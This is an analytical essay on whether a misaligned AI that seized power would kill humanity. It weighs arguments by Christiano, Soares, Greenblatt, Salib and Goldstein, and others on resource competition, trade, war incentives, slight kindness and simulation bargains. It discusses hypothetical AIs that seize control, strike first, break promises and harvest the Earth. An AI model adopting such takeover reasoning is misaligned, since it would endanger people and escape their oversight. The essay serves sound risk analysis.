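But the AI would start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories are. Prospect's *why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* describes the obstacles to moving data centres into orbit. Launches are expensive, cosmic radiation makes unshielded chips unreliable, and there is no air to carry heat away. A superintelligence could presumably overcome these problems, but it would have to build its first spacecraft in factories on Earth. The more industry it had here, the sooner it could expand into space.

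Keeping the Earth habitable would therefore slow the AI down. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. If the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible over the whole future, a delay that short would barely reduce the total. The expansion of the universe would carry a few galaxies out of reach during the delay, but the AI could still reach a vast number of others.

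If an impatient AI values everything 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to achieve by nearly 1 per cent. An AI racing against others could lose even more. Redwood Research adds that impatience also makes an AI less likely to take over, since much of what it wants may have lost its value by the time the takeover is complete.

An AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips, with no deadline, loses nothing by waiting, as long as it can still be sure of finishing. By contrast, Christiano mentions an AI that might want to turn the Earth specifically into a giant data centre, a goal it couldn't achieve by using material from elsewhere instead.

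These differences matter a great deal if an AI has some reason to spare people, because it then has to weigh that reason against the delay. An indifferent AI has no such reason, so it would not keep the Earth habitable if that meant making even one fewer paperclip. Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it can use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, and it would take energy from the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more than it used up.

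A few tonnes of firewood in a remote mountain valley might not be worth collecting, and if an AI killed people only by taking their land and food, those in the valley could survive. The RAND team thought people's dispersal was one of the main reasons extinction would be so difficult to cause. But people in the valley also need sunlight and tolerable temperatures, and an AI could change both without sending a machine there. Waste heat and the loss of sunlight therefore make extinction much more plausible than the seizure of farmland does.

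The dependence premise therefore supports the claim that an AI will end human life as a side effect if it has secure control, gives no weight to people and expands its industry without limit. Even relative optimists about survival accept something close to this. Redwood Research considers human extinction unlikely even after an AI takeover, but it expects everyone to die if the AIs hold effectively all power and neither want to keep people alive nor are rewarded by somebody else for doing so.

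Facts about energy and heat can't show whether an AI would be indifferent to people. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. That forecast needs a further argument that the AI wouldn't care about people even slightly. Soares acknowledges this in his exchange with Christiano, who thinks pure indifference is one of the less likely reasons for an AI to kill people.

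## Whether an AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking from them

An AI that did not care whether people lived might still leave them alone if they were useful to it. People trade every day with strangers whose welfare they hardly care about. Competition for resources therefore leads to extinction only if an AI gains more by taking what people have than by trading with them.

### Comparative advantage

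The usual reason for expecting trade is the law of comparative advantage, associated with the economist David Ricardo. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the law gives people no protection against a superintelligence, illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
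|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. To make 30 of each on its own, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. Now suppose Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours and makes 15 hot dogs in 9, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania works 45 instead of 50.

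Suppose the country of Freedonia can bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania can bake only 1.5. At any price between those two figures, such as two buns per hot dog, both countries do better by trading. People and an AI a thousand times better than them at everything would also both gain from trade, as long as the AI's advantage was greater at some tasks than at others. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It couldn't use the same computing power both to steer repair robots and to search for primes, so it might give people something they value, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining its servers.

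But the theorem compares trade with no trade, not with conquest, and it assumes that both parties go on existing and keep what they own. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America. Europeans could have gained by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but the land could have been worth more to the settlers than the trade.

The same can be true of an AI and a single worker. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, which a wheat field of about 600 square metres can supply. Solar panels on that field would generate about 18,000 watts. If an AI worker as productive as a person needs 1,000 watts for its chips and cooling, the field can support either one person or 18 AI workers. Trading with the person is still better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the field is better than either unless the person produces as much as 18 AI workers.

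An AI that could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner would have a reason to replace them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares this to keeping cows, which he suggests people do partly because nobody can yet turn the same ingredients into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may collapse.

### What happened to the horses

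Working horses are the standard example of labour that became worth less than its upkeep. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do things that no tractor could, such as feeding themselves on grass, so they presumably kept a comparative advantage in something. But engines made hauling and ploughing so cheap that a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that people could be in the same position, because no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay above any particular threshold.

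Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for an economy's output to show how this could happen:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AIs multiply the labour supply by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall only by half, and doubling A would make up for that. Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years, but that it will eventually approach physical limits while land stays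 scarce. In January 2025 he estimated a roughly one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

*What about the horses* replies that this argument treats AIs as perfect substitutes for people. For that to be true, an AI would have to do the work of the same number of people at every task, as an engine did the work of roughly the same number of horses at everything horses did. But an AI might do the work of a thousand programmers and only two economists. People can also use new technology, unlike horses, which can't drive tractors. And people who own AIs will spend some of their income on things that other people make.

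The difficulty is that AIs are easy to copy. As one commenter points out, a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Even if AIs are only twice as good as economists, their owners can run more of them until nobody will pay an economist more than the AI costs to run. Where people keep a slight advantage at some task, extra AIs can make up the difference, just as manufacturers built more engines for jobs at which engines were only slightly better than horses. Wages could still be high while technology is improving quickly, but the ease of copying AIs is a good reason not to rely on wages staying high forever.

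Property is one protection that people have and horses lacked. Barnett stresses that he isn't predicting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But that income is only as safe as the laws that protect it, and comparative advantage gives a powerful AI no reason to obey the law.

### Why an AI might prefer peace

War destroys things that both sides want. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

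This reason for peace weakens as the AI becomes stronger. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources. Fighting would then get it about 98 per cent of resources on average, so it would offer people at most 2 per cent, though even that might be enough to feed everyone. But if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to offer anything.

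A bargain also has to last. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that lasting bargains would be especially difficult between people and AIs, because their relative power could change suddenly and neither side could easily measure the other's strength. An AI that accepts an even split this year may be able to take everything next year. People who expect this have a reason to attack first, which gives an AI that recognizes their incentive a reason to attack before they do.

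Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Present law makes this worse because an AI is its developer's property and can be deleted or retrained at will, so an AI with its own goals has little to lose by rebelling.

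Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a war there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each of these trades is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, so 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack. As real-world evidence, Salib and Goldstein cite a review of research on trade and war that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

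The figure of 1,667 trades is correct only if the AI values later trades as much as earlier ones. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but at or below that threshold no number of trades would be enough. A δ above 0.9994 is plausible for an AI that makes thousands of trades a day, but an AI that trades once a year would need extraordinary patience.

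A more serious problem is that the payoff from attacking never grows in this model. A paperclip maximiser that seized everything would use it to build more factories, and it might grow faster without people than with them. So the argument for peace still depends on people providing something worth more than the resources they use.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this. They think people could go on providing it for a long time if the AI were mainly short of chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a more capable AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. Perhaps it would, but an AI short of chips can also build more chip factories, which need energy and land. For an AI that expands without limit, a shortage of chips therefore looks temporary.

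Salib and Goldstein also accept that AIs could use their new rights to become rich and then powerful enough to do without people. The law could try to prevent this by forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, with loss of property as the penalty. But if an AI is already overwhelmingly powerful, they think humans would die whether or not it had rights.

### Getting rich within the law

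Matthew Barnett has also argued that AIs would have little reason to rob people, even if they could. If their work is far more valuable than human work, they can become much richer than people by selling it. They also need their own property to be secure, because other AIs could rob them. Today's most advanced AI will be obsolete in a few years, so it has a reason to support laws that protect the old and unproductive, much as younger people have a reason not to let the state seize the savings of everyone over 80.

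This is a good argument for law among AIs. But a group can respect property among its own members and deny it to outsiders, as European settlers often did. People would benefit only if AIs saw a threat to human property as a threat to their own. That is more likely if people and AIs own shares in the same companies and use the same courts, and if no simple rule separates human owners from AI owners.

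The temptation to steal might also be greatest early on, because people would still own nearly everything. If AIs had lawfully built an economy a thousand times the size of ours, all human property would be about 0.1% of the total, and seizing it might not be worth the damage to the legal system. This is one reason to think a slow transition would be safer than a sudden one.

Even AIs that obeyed the law could endanger people who live on wages. Barnett describes a future in which AIs compete for land to power their computers, raising its price until an ordinary worker can't afford food. People who owned land or shares could survive, and governments that still had the power could tax the AIs' income to feed everyone else.

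### Four situations with a superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for paperclips. He considers four situations, each leaving people in a weaker position than the last.

In the first case, people can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI will trade if people would carry out the punishment and that would leave the AI worse off than trading. People will carry it out only if doing so leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. The threat no longer protects people once the AI can evade any punishment, which is the situation Bostrom has in mind.

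In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs control different territories. If an AI takes everything people produce, they will move to a rival's territory, and the rival will get some of their future output. The AI may therefore take only part of what they produce. People lose this protection if they can't move or if the AIs agree not to compete for them.

In the third, a single AI rules everyone. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a secure ruler has a stake in his subjects' prosperity because he can tax them again next year. Let S be what the AI gets this year by taking everything, T what it gets each year from a tax, and s what it gets in each later year after it has taken everything. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers to tax when

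δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The same condition applies in the second situation, where s is the income left after people flee. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people as long as it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. A superintelligence might be very patient, since it could keep backups of itself and wouldn't die of old age. Thompson therefore expects a "rational autocrat" that would even provide healthcare and education if these raised output. People would survive, but as subjects or slaves, so humanity would still be disempowered.

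The condition protects people only because Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more from taxing people than it would after ruining them. If the AI can replace people with machines that use the land better, s might be 60 instead of 10. The AI would then lose 20 a year by keeping people. No amount of patience would make taxation worthwhile, because a more patient AI would give more weight to those future losses.

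Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. A superintelligence might leave zinc mining to people because its own thinking was better spent designing spacecraft. But it could also design a simple mining robot, which, unlike human miners, wouldn't need farmland.

In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in what they do afterwards. Thompson bases his model on research into bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so there is almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Otherwise it ignores them and they live at subsistence level. This refusal works against a bandit who wants zinc that nobody has mined yet, but not against an AI that wants the ground under the farms, because people can withhold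 their work but not the land.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for anything people make but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, since such an AI would value only their land, energy and materials, which it could take anyway.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is short-sighted. This is true if the AI depends on what people produce, but if it can replace them, the first two conditions are enough.

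### The facts that would decide the matter

Whether an AI would gain more by trading with people depends mostly on how much their work is worth compared with the land and energy that keep them alive. *Learning more from horse employment history* discusses a simple model in which people stay employed if technology that makes them more productive keeps pace with technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year and the second by more than 10 per cent, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. At 1.5 and 10 per cent, the second grows about elevenfold relative to the first over 30 years.

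How much an AI would lose in a conflict with people depends partly on preparation. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. People could live without those chips much more easily than the AI could. The threat would no longer deter the AI if it found a way to disable the system, or if it had enough chips and factories of its own elsewhere.

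Rival AIs would help people only if at least one had a reason to shelter or defend them. Several AIs that wanted the same farmland could agree to divide it, and having more of them wouldn't make the farmers any safer.

How far ahead an AI looks affects both whether and when it would attack. A short-sighted AI may loot whatever it can reach, which is why Thompson warns against making AIs short-sighted as a safety measure. A far-sighted AI would protect workers it expected to need. While people still run the mines and chip factories, their work is valuable to the AI and it would lose a lot in a war, but both could change as machines take over the work. An AI that foresaw this could trade honestly with people for decades while still planning to take their land eventually.

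## Whether slight concern for people would keep them alive

Once an AI has no further use for people's work, they survive only if it has some other reason to spare them. That reason might not have to be strong, because a superintelligence could keep people alive using a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually own.

### The price of sparing people

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares give this figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They also calculate that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Maintaining the gap would take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than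 the Earth does, so the gap would have to move from one set of collectors to the next. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from the planet.

An AI that kept people alive would probably lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it left them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that if it slowed down to keep the Earth habitable, it would miss some galaxies, but these would amount to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could lose less by wrecking the environment and keeping people in shelters. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploads, might use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total.

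Even these small fractions are large amounts because the total is enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach of a civilisation starting from Earth. A billionth of that is four galaxies. If each galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars.

Suppose an AI divides its resources among its goals, with one millionth going to keeping people alive. That is a thousand times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth, and it leaves practically everything for the AI's other projects. If the AI assigned nothing to people, it would take that last billionth too. A difference that would hardly affect anything else the AI did would therefore decide whether everyone died.

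The outcome is different for an AI that puts a fixed value on each life. The paperclip maximiser that values a person at a million paperclips would trade all of humanity for a metal asteroid just over a kilometre across, and losing a single galaxy would be far worse for it than losing humanity. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it can use. Killing everyone would lose it the value of eight million stars, but even the uploads, at a trillionth of its resources, would use up the resources of 400 million stars, so this AI would let people die. Slight concern protects people reliably only if it grows with the AI's wealth, as a share of a budget does.

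### Why training might produce slight concern

In a comment on Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that whether an AI would kill people depends mainly on its slight preferences about them. It would gain so little from using their resources that even a very weak preference for them to live or die would matter more.

He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects minds shaped by training to be similarly messy. An AI would have dealt with people, owed its existence to them and had good reason, at first, to regard them as important. He sees many ways it could come to care about them a little. He could accept a 50 per cent chance that an AI would care about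 people at all, one way or the other, but thinks 10 per cent is too low.

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano uses humans as evidence, because he thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to helping whatever weaker creatures exist get what they want. As he understands Soares and Yudkowsky, they are about 90 per cent confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. For them to be right, an AI would have to be a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed.

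One objection is that people look for kindness in other minds only because humans happen to be kind. Christiano thinks this would be a good objection if people expected AIs to enjoy art because humans do. But any species that builds a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, whatever the species itself is like.

Another objection is that human kindness is an accident of evolution, a side effect of feelings for relatives and babies. Christiano answers that training an AI could also produce kindness by accident. Developers reward AIs for pleasing people and for seeming kind, and train them on text by people who value kindness. Yudkowsky lists about ten peculiarities of human history that helped to make people kind, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano thinks so many separate causes suggest that kindness is less of a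 fluke, because a different kind of mind would probably have some other causes of kindness.

Christiano takes more seriously the counterargument that training could eventually remove an AI's kindness if kindness often lowered its score. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to notice every occasion when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He accepts this, but thinks kindness would have to be a real handicap in training, and a preference that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources would hardly be one.

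Human treatment of animals is weak evidence because it comes from a single species, and the record is mixed. A commenter on the debate points out that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* answers that farm animals suffer because they are useful, and that the species people now allow to die out are those that are difficult or expensive to preserve. It argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and could preserve them with very few resources. It compares people to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans probably wouldn't want to destroy if leaving it alone were safe and took almost no resources. This is a reasonable answer about a superintelligence that already has secure control, but it is less reassuring about an AI that is still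 fighting for control.

### Why a low price is not a reason to pay

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System doesn't ensure that an AI would leave the Earth alone. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had at the time. Arnault wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford to.

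The supplement to the book makes the same point with examples that take fewer resources. Anyone could keep a pile of exactly forty-one stones at home, but almost nobody does. Few people give the nearest anthill enough sugar for it to have plenty of food. An AI could spare the power to keep people alive, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the AI would do so only if it preferred this to every other use of the same 800 gigawatts.

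The analogy refutes the argument from the size of the Solar System but not Christiano's, because he agrees that an AI needs some reason to spare people and argues that it would probably have one. Yudkowsky's best addition is that an AI with a great many random wants could still have none that concerned people. If Arnault bought random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are many more possible purchases than that. But people would not be a random subject for an AI, because they would have built it, trained it and talked to it.

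One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* notes that Jeff Bezos paid for an expedition that raised engines of the Apollo 11 rocket from the seabed, and gave them to the Smithsonian. This example supports each side a little, because the very rich sometimes preserve things that are useless to them, but nobody else chooses which things or how.

Soares goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, and to keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. If he is right, developers whose AI takes over the world have probably also failed to give it this slight concern. The commenter who imagined the star-counting AI reasons the same way, and puts the chance that training would leave it with a suitable preference at about 1 per cent.

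Christiano answers that humans evolved to be slightly kind to other species without anyone intending it, so failing to produce a trait deliberately is weak evidence that it won't appear by accident. Slight concern also demands much less than full alignment, which requires an AI to put people's interests ahead of its own projects when the two conflict badly. An AI with slight concern only has to avoid killing everyone for a negligible gain. In both cases, though, it is difficult to make the AI care about actual people and not something that resembles them.

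### Pseudokindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean giving some weight to the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Soares prefers "pseudokindness", because "kindness" has too many associations. He accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks there are many other ways to satisfy preferences, and most would go badly.

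*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, gives examples of what an AI might do if it cared a little about "free people getting what they want":

- It could grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed.
- It could keep people from harming each other but let them ruin their own minds with foolish wishes.
- It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
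- It could count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.
- It could move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes dictator for good.

An AI's other preferences might also interfere with its concern for people. People who love nature would still like to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and some would like to stop parasites from eating animals alive. With more power, they would change more of the nature they meant to preserve. An AI that liked having humans around could similarly alter them to suit its other preferences. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* people, but if it replaced humans with a substitute it preferred, he would still count those humans as dead.

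Christiano finds this picture of kindness strange. If people tried to help some weaker creatures, and the creatures objected that the help was as bad as murder, most people would stop and try something else. Listening to the creatures would be enough, even without a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Soares replies that the danger is changes the creatures accept. The creatures could agree to each small step and still end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

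Soares is right that such changes could be disastrous, but they are a poor reason to expect extinction. An AI that asked people's permission before each step would at least learn that they didn't want to die. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with random goals would keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, because messy training might commonly produce preferences about existing agents.

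Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* distinguishes between wanting the universe to contain a certain pattern, such as happy human-like creatures, and being nice, which means giving the preferences of others some weight of their own. An AI that only wanted the pattern could kill everyone, just as a paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") would, because existing people are unlikely to fit the pattern exactly and their bodies take up matter that could go into better examples. A nice AI would have a reason not to kill people who don't want to die, even if it could replace them with happier ones.

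Slight concern therefore protects living people only if it is of Carlsmith's second kind or if the pattern happens to include them. Even concern for humanity's future might not protect them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives later, when that was more convenient.

Oliver Habryka, who took part in the same debate, doubts that concern for existing people would last. He suspects that if he thought about kindness for long enough, he might stop giving special weight to people who happen to be alive now over everyone who could exist instead. An AI that cared about people today could reach the same conclusion and replace them. Christiano doesn't believe that humans would give up 99 per cent of their concern for existing creatures in this way, however long they reflected.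 Another participant argues that an agent with any real kindness would try to avoid reflection that would lead to a cruel result. Habryka replies that the agent wouldn't find the result cruel, because its standards would have changed during the reflection.

An AI could also pick up human preferences that are worse for people than indifference. One commenter asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, such as a taste for arbitrary power over others. The commenter would rather die than find out. Christiano thinks such cruelty is entirely possible. He objects only to the assumption that an AI would have no feelings about people and would therefore kill them for a small gain.

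### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI that cares slightly about people would still let its industry kill them.

The AI might be impatient. If it would lose nearly 1 per cent of all it hopes for by waiting a month, it would lose about ten million times as much as a patient AI would, so its concern for people would have to be correspondingly stronger to keep them alive.

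Several AIs might be racing to expand, and even one that would gladly wait might not dare to while its rivals kept building. A commenter on the Christiano–Soares debate adds that a race would select for ruthlessness, because the AIs that grab resources most effectively would build more successors like themselves. Small traces of kindness could disappear over many generations. The race would have to last long enough, though, and AIs that could make firm agreements might end it early.

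An AI might also fail to act on its weak preferences. People and organisations rarely act on their least important wishes, even those that need very few resources, because thinking about them and arranging something takes more effort than the result is worth. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for a superintelligence, because it would have far more attention to spare.

Slight concern for people does little to prevent deaths during a takeover. If killing a billion people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98 to 99 per cent, sparing them would mean giving up about a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain. An AI willing to give up only a billionth to keep people alive would not spare them. Only an AI that ranked people's lives among its main priorities would do much more to avoid killing them.

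### Payment from other civilisations

Even an AI with no concern for people might spare them in return for payment from someone else, such as an alien civilisation it meets while expanding through space. If aliens might value living humans or records of their brains, an AI could keep some in the hope of selling them. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. A sceptic who commented on Greenblatt's notes thinks the aliens would need an unusual sort of kindness, since they would have to mind losing these particular humans even if they could create a trillion other happy beings instead.

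A trade that keeps people alive might even be possible without contact between the parties. Two people in separate rooms who can't communicate may still exchange favours if they can accurately predict each other's decisions. Each wants a favour from the other, and does one only if he predicts that the other will return it. This is called acausal trade. Similarly, a distant civilisation that wants people like us to survive might make some paperclips for an AI it will never meet, if it predicts that the AI will spare the people who made it.

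In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) turns this into a concrete plan. If humanity aligns its AI and spreads across the universe, it then runs many simulations of societies about to build superintelligence, so realistic that a newly powerful AI inside one can't tell it from reality. Some of the simulated AIs take over. If one of them leaves people alone and alters itself so that it can never harm them, humanity rewards it with ten real planets. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

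Now suppose that humanity fails and a real paperclip maximiser takes over. It has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. If the probability of that is p, sparing people gains it 10p planets on average and loses it the Earth with probability 1 − p. It does better by sparing them whenever

10p > 1 − p

which is true if p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to alter itself while it is still too weak to investigate whether it is in a simulation. If it later becomes sure that it is in the real world, it will no longer be able to harm people.

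The calculation leaves out the delay. If sparing people would make a real AI lose even one galaxy, ten planets would be far too few, and the simulators would have to offer several galaxies. They would have enough, since a billionth of their resources would be about four galaxies, but fewer people might be willing to give up that much. Matolcsi also acknowledges that humans who win in one world would be giving up planets where they could have built something wonderful, in order to rescue humans who lost in another.

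Soares rejects the hope that an AI would spare humans as part of a trade with distant agents. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he warns against thinking that agents capable of such trades are friendly, because they trade only when it furthers their own goals. A paperclip maximiser would cooperate with a distant stranger, but only if this led to more paperclips. It would therefore need a positive reason to believe that someone would reward it for being nice to humans, and he sees no particular reason to expect such a reward from simulations.

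He also doubts that the winners would have enough resources to do this. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every chance event happens in all possible ways, each in its own branch of reality. Humans in successful branches could then offer resources to the AIs in failed ones. But estimating humanity's chance of success at 20 per cent doesn't imply that a fifth of the branches succeed. The estimate may only reflect people's ignorance of an outcome that is already practically certain. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, only one branch in 2^75, or about 38 billion trillion, succeeds. Dividing all the stars that humans in the successful branches could reach among the failed branches would then give each about a hundredth of a star.

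Matolcsi doesn't believe that humanity's chances are that poor, and suggests counting branches from 200 years ago, when much more was undecided. In a related reply to Soares, Greenblatt argued that if only one in a thousand civilisations whose prospects look about as good as ours keeps control of its AI, each one that does has to rescue about a thousand others. At a billionth of its resources for each, that comes to a millionth altogether.

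Soares still doubts whether the winners would want to spend resources on a rescue. A civilisation competent enough to succeed could find better uses for them, such as insuring itself against dangers closer to home or creating new happy people. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could provide the resources, and offers to be part of it. This answer is reasonable, since many people would give up a distant galaxy to save eight billion lives, but it assumes that the minority still exists and controls its own resources in the far future.

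People can't simply make a similar bargain with an AI before it takes over. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, also from the book's supplement, describes a deal in which people let an AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the universe. Nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it was strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two superintelligences might similarly inspect each other's workings and make a deal that both would keep. Humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise after becoming far more intelligent, so it can accept their offer and give nothing in return.

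Rescue would then depend on distant civilisations giving the AI something in return for keeping people alive. Nobody has observed such civilisations, and the AI would have to take them seriously in the middle of a takeover, when it might still be bad at predicting them. Soares allows that people might end up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that an AI has turned into a computer, though he thinks most people would call many of these outcomes death.

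### How many people would die

In 2025 Greenblatt combined these considerations into a rough estimate of what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or because others would give them something in return. He puts the chance that a small motive would be too weak at about 20 per cent, for reasons such as impatience and races. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. He then raises people's chances of survival slightly, because some AIs might care much more than this and others might not want to expand quickly.

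| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Greenblatt puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25 per cent, where extinction means that everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die on average, which brings the expected deaths to about half of humanity. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains so thoroughly that they become somebody else, but not if they agree to become uploads.

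The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. The sceptical commenter on his notes gives no more than 10 to 15 per cent for any concern at all, including concern that might come from trade with aliens or other branches. With 12 per cent in place of 85, and the same allowance for impatience and races, the chance of a motive strong enough to save people falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Industrial expansion would then kill nearly everyone in most takeovers. There is little evidence for either figure, because nobody has observed how an AI with secure power treats people.

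John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that an AI would probably kill either very few people or everybody. He thinks people would fight back if machines were boiling the oceans, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

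Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles has that result. He thinks an AI would likewise need just the right mix of power and restraint to kill billions of people but spare the rest. He also expects a rogue AI to be less rational than Greenblatt's calculations assume. He notes that when today's systems defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and such an AI might attack everyone even at great risk to itself.

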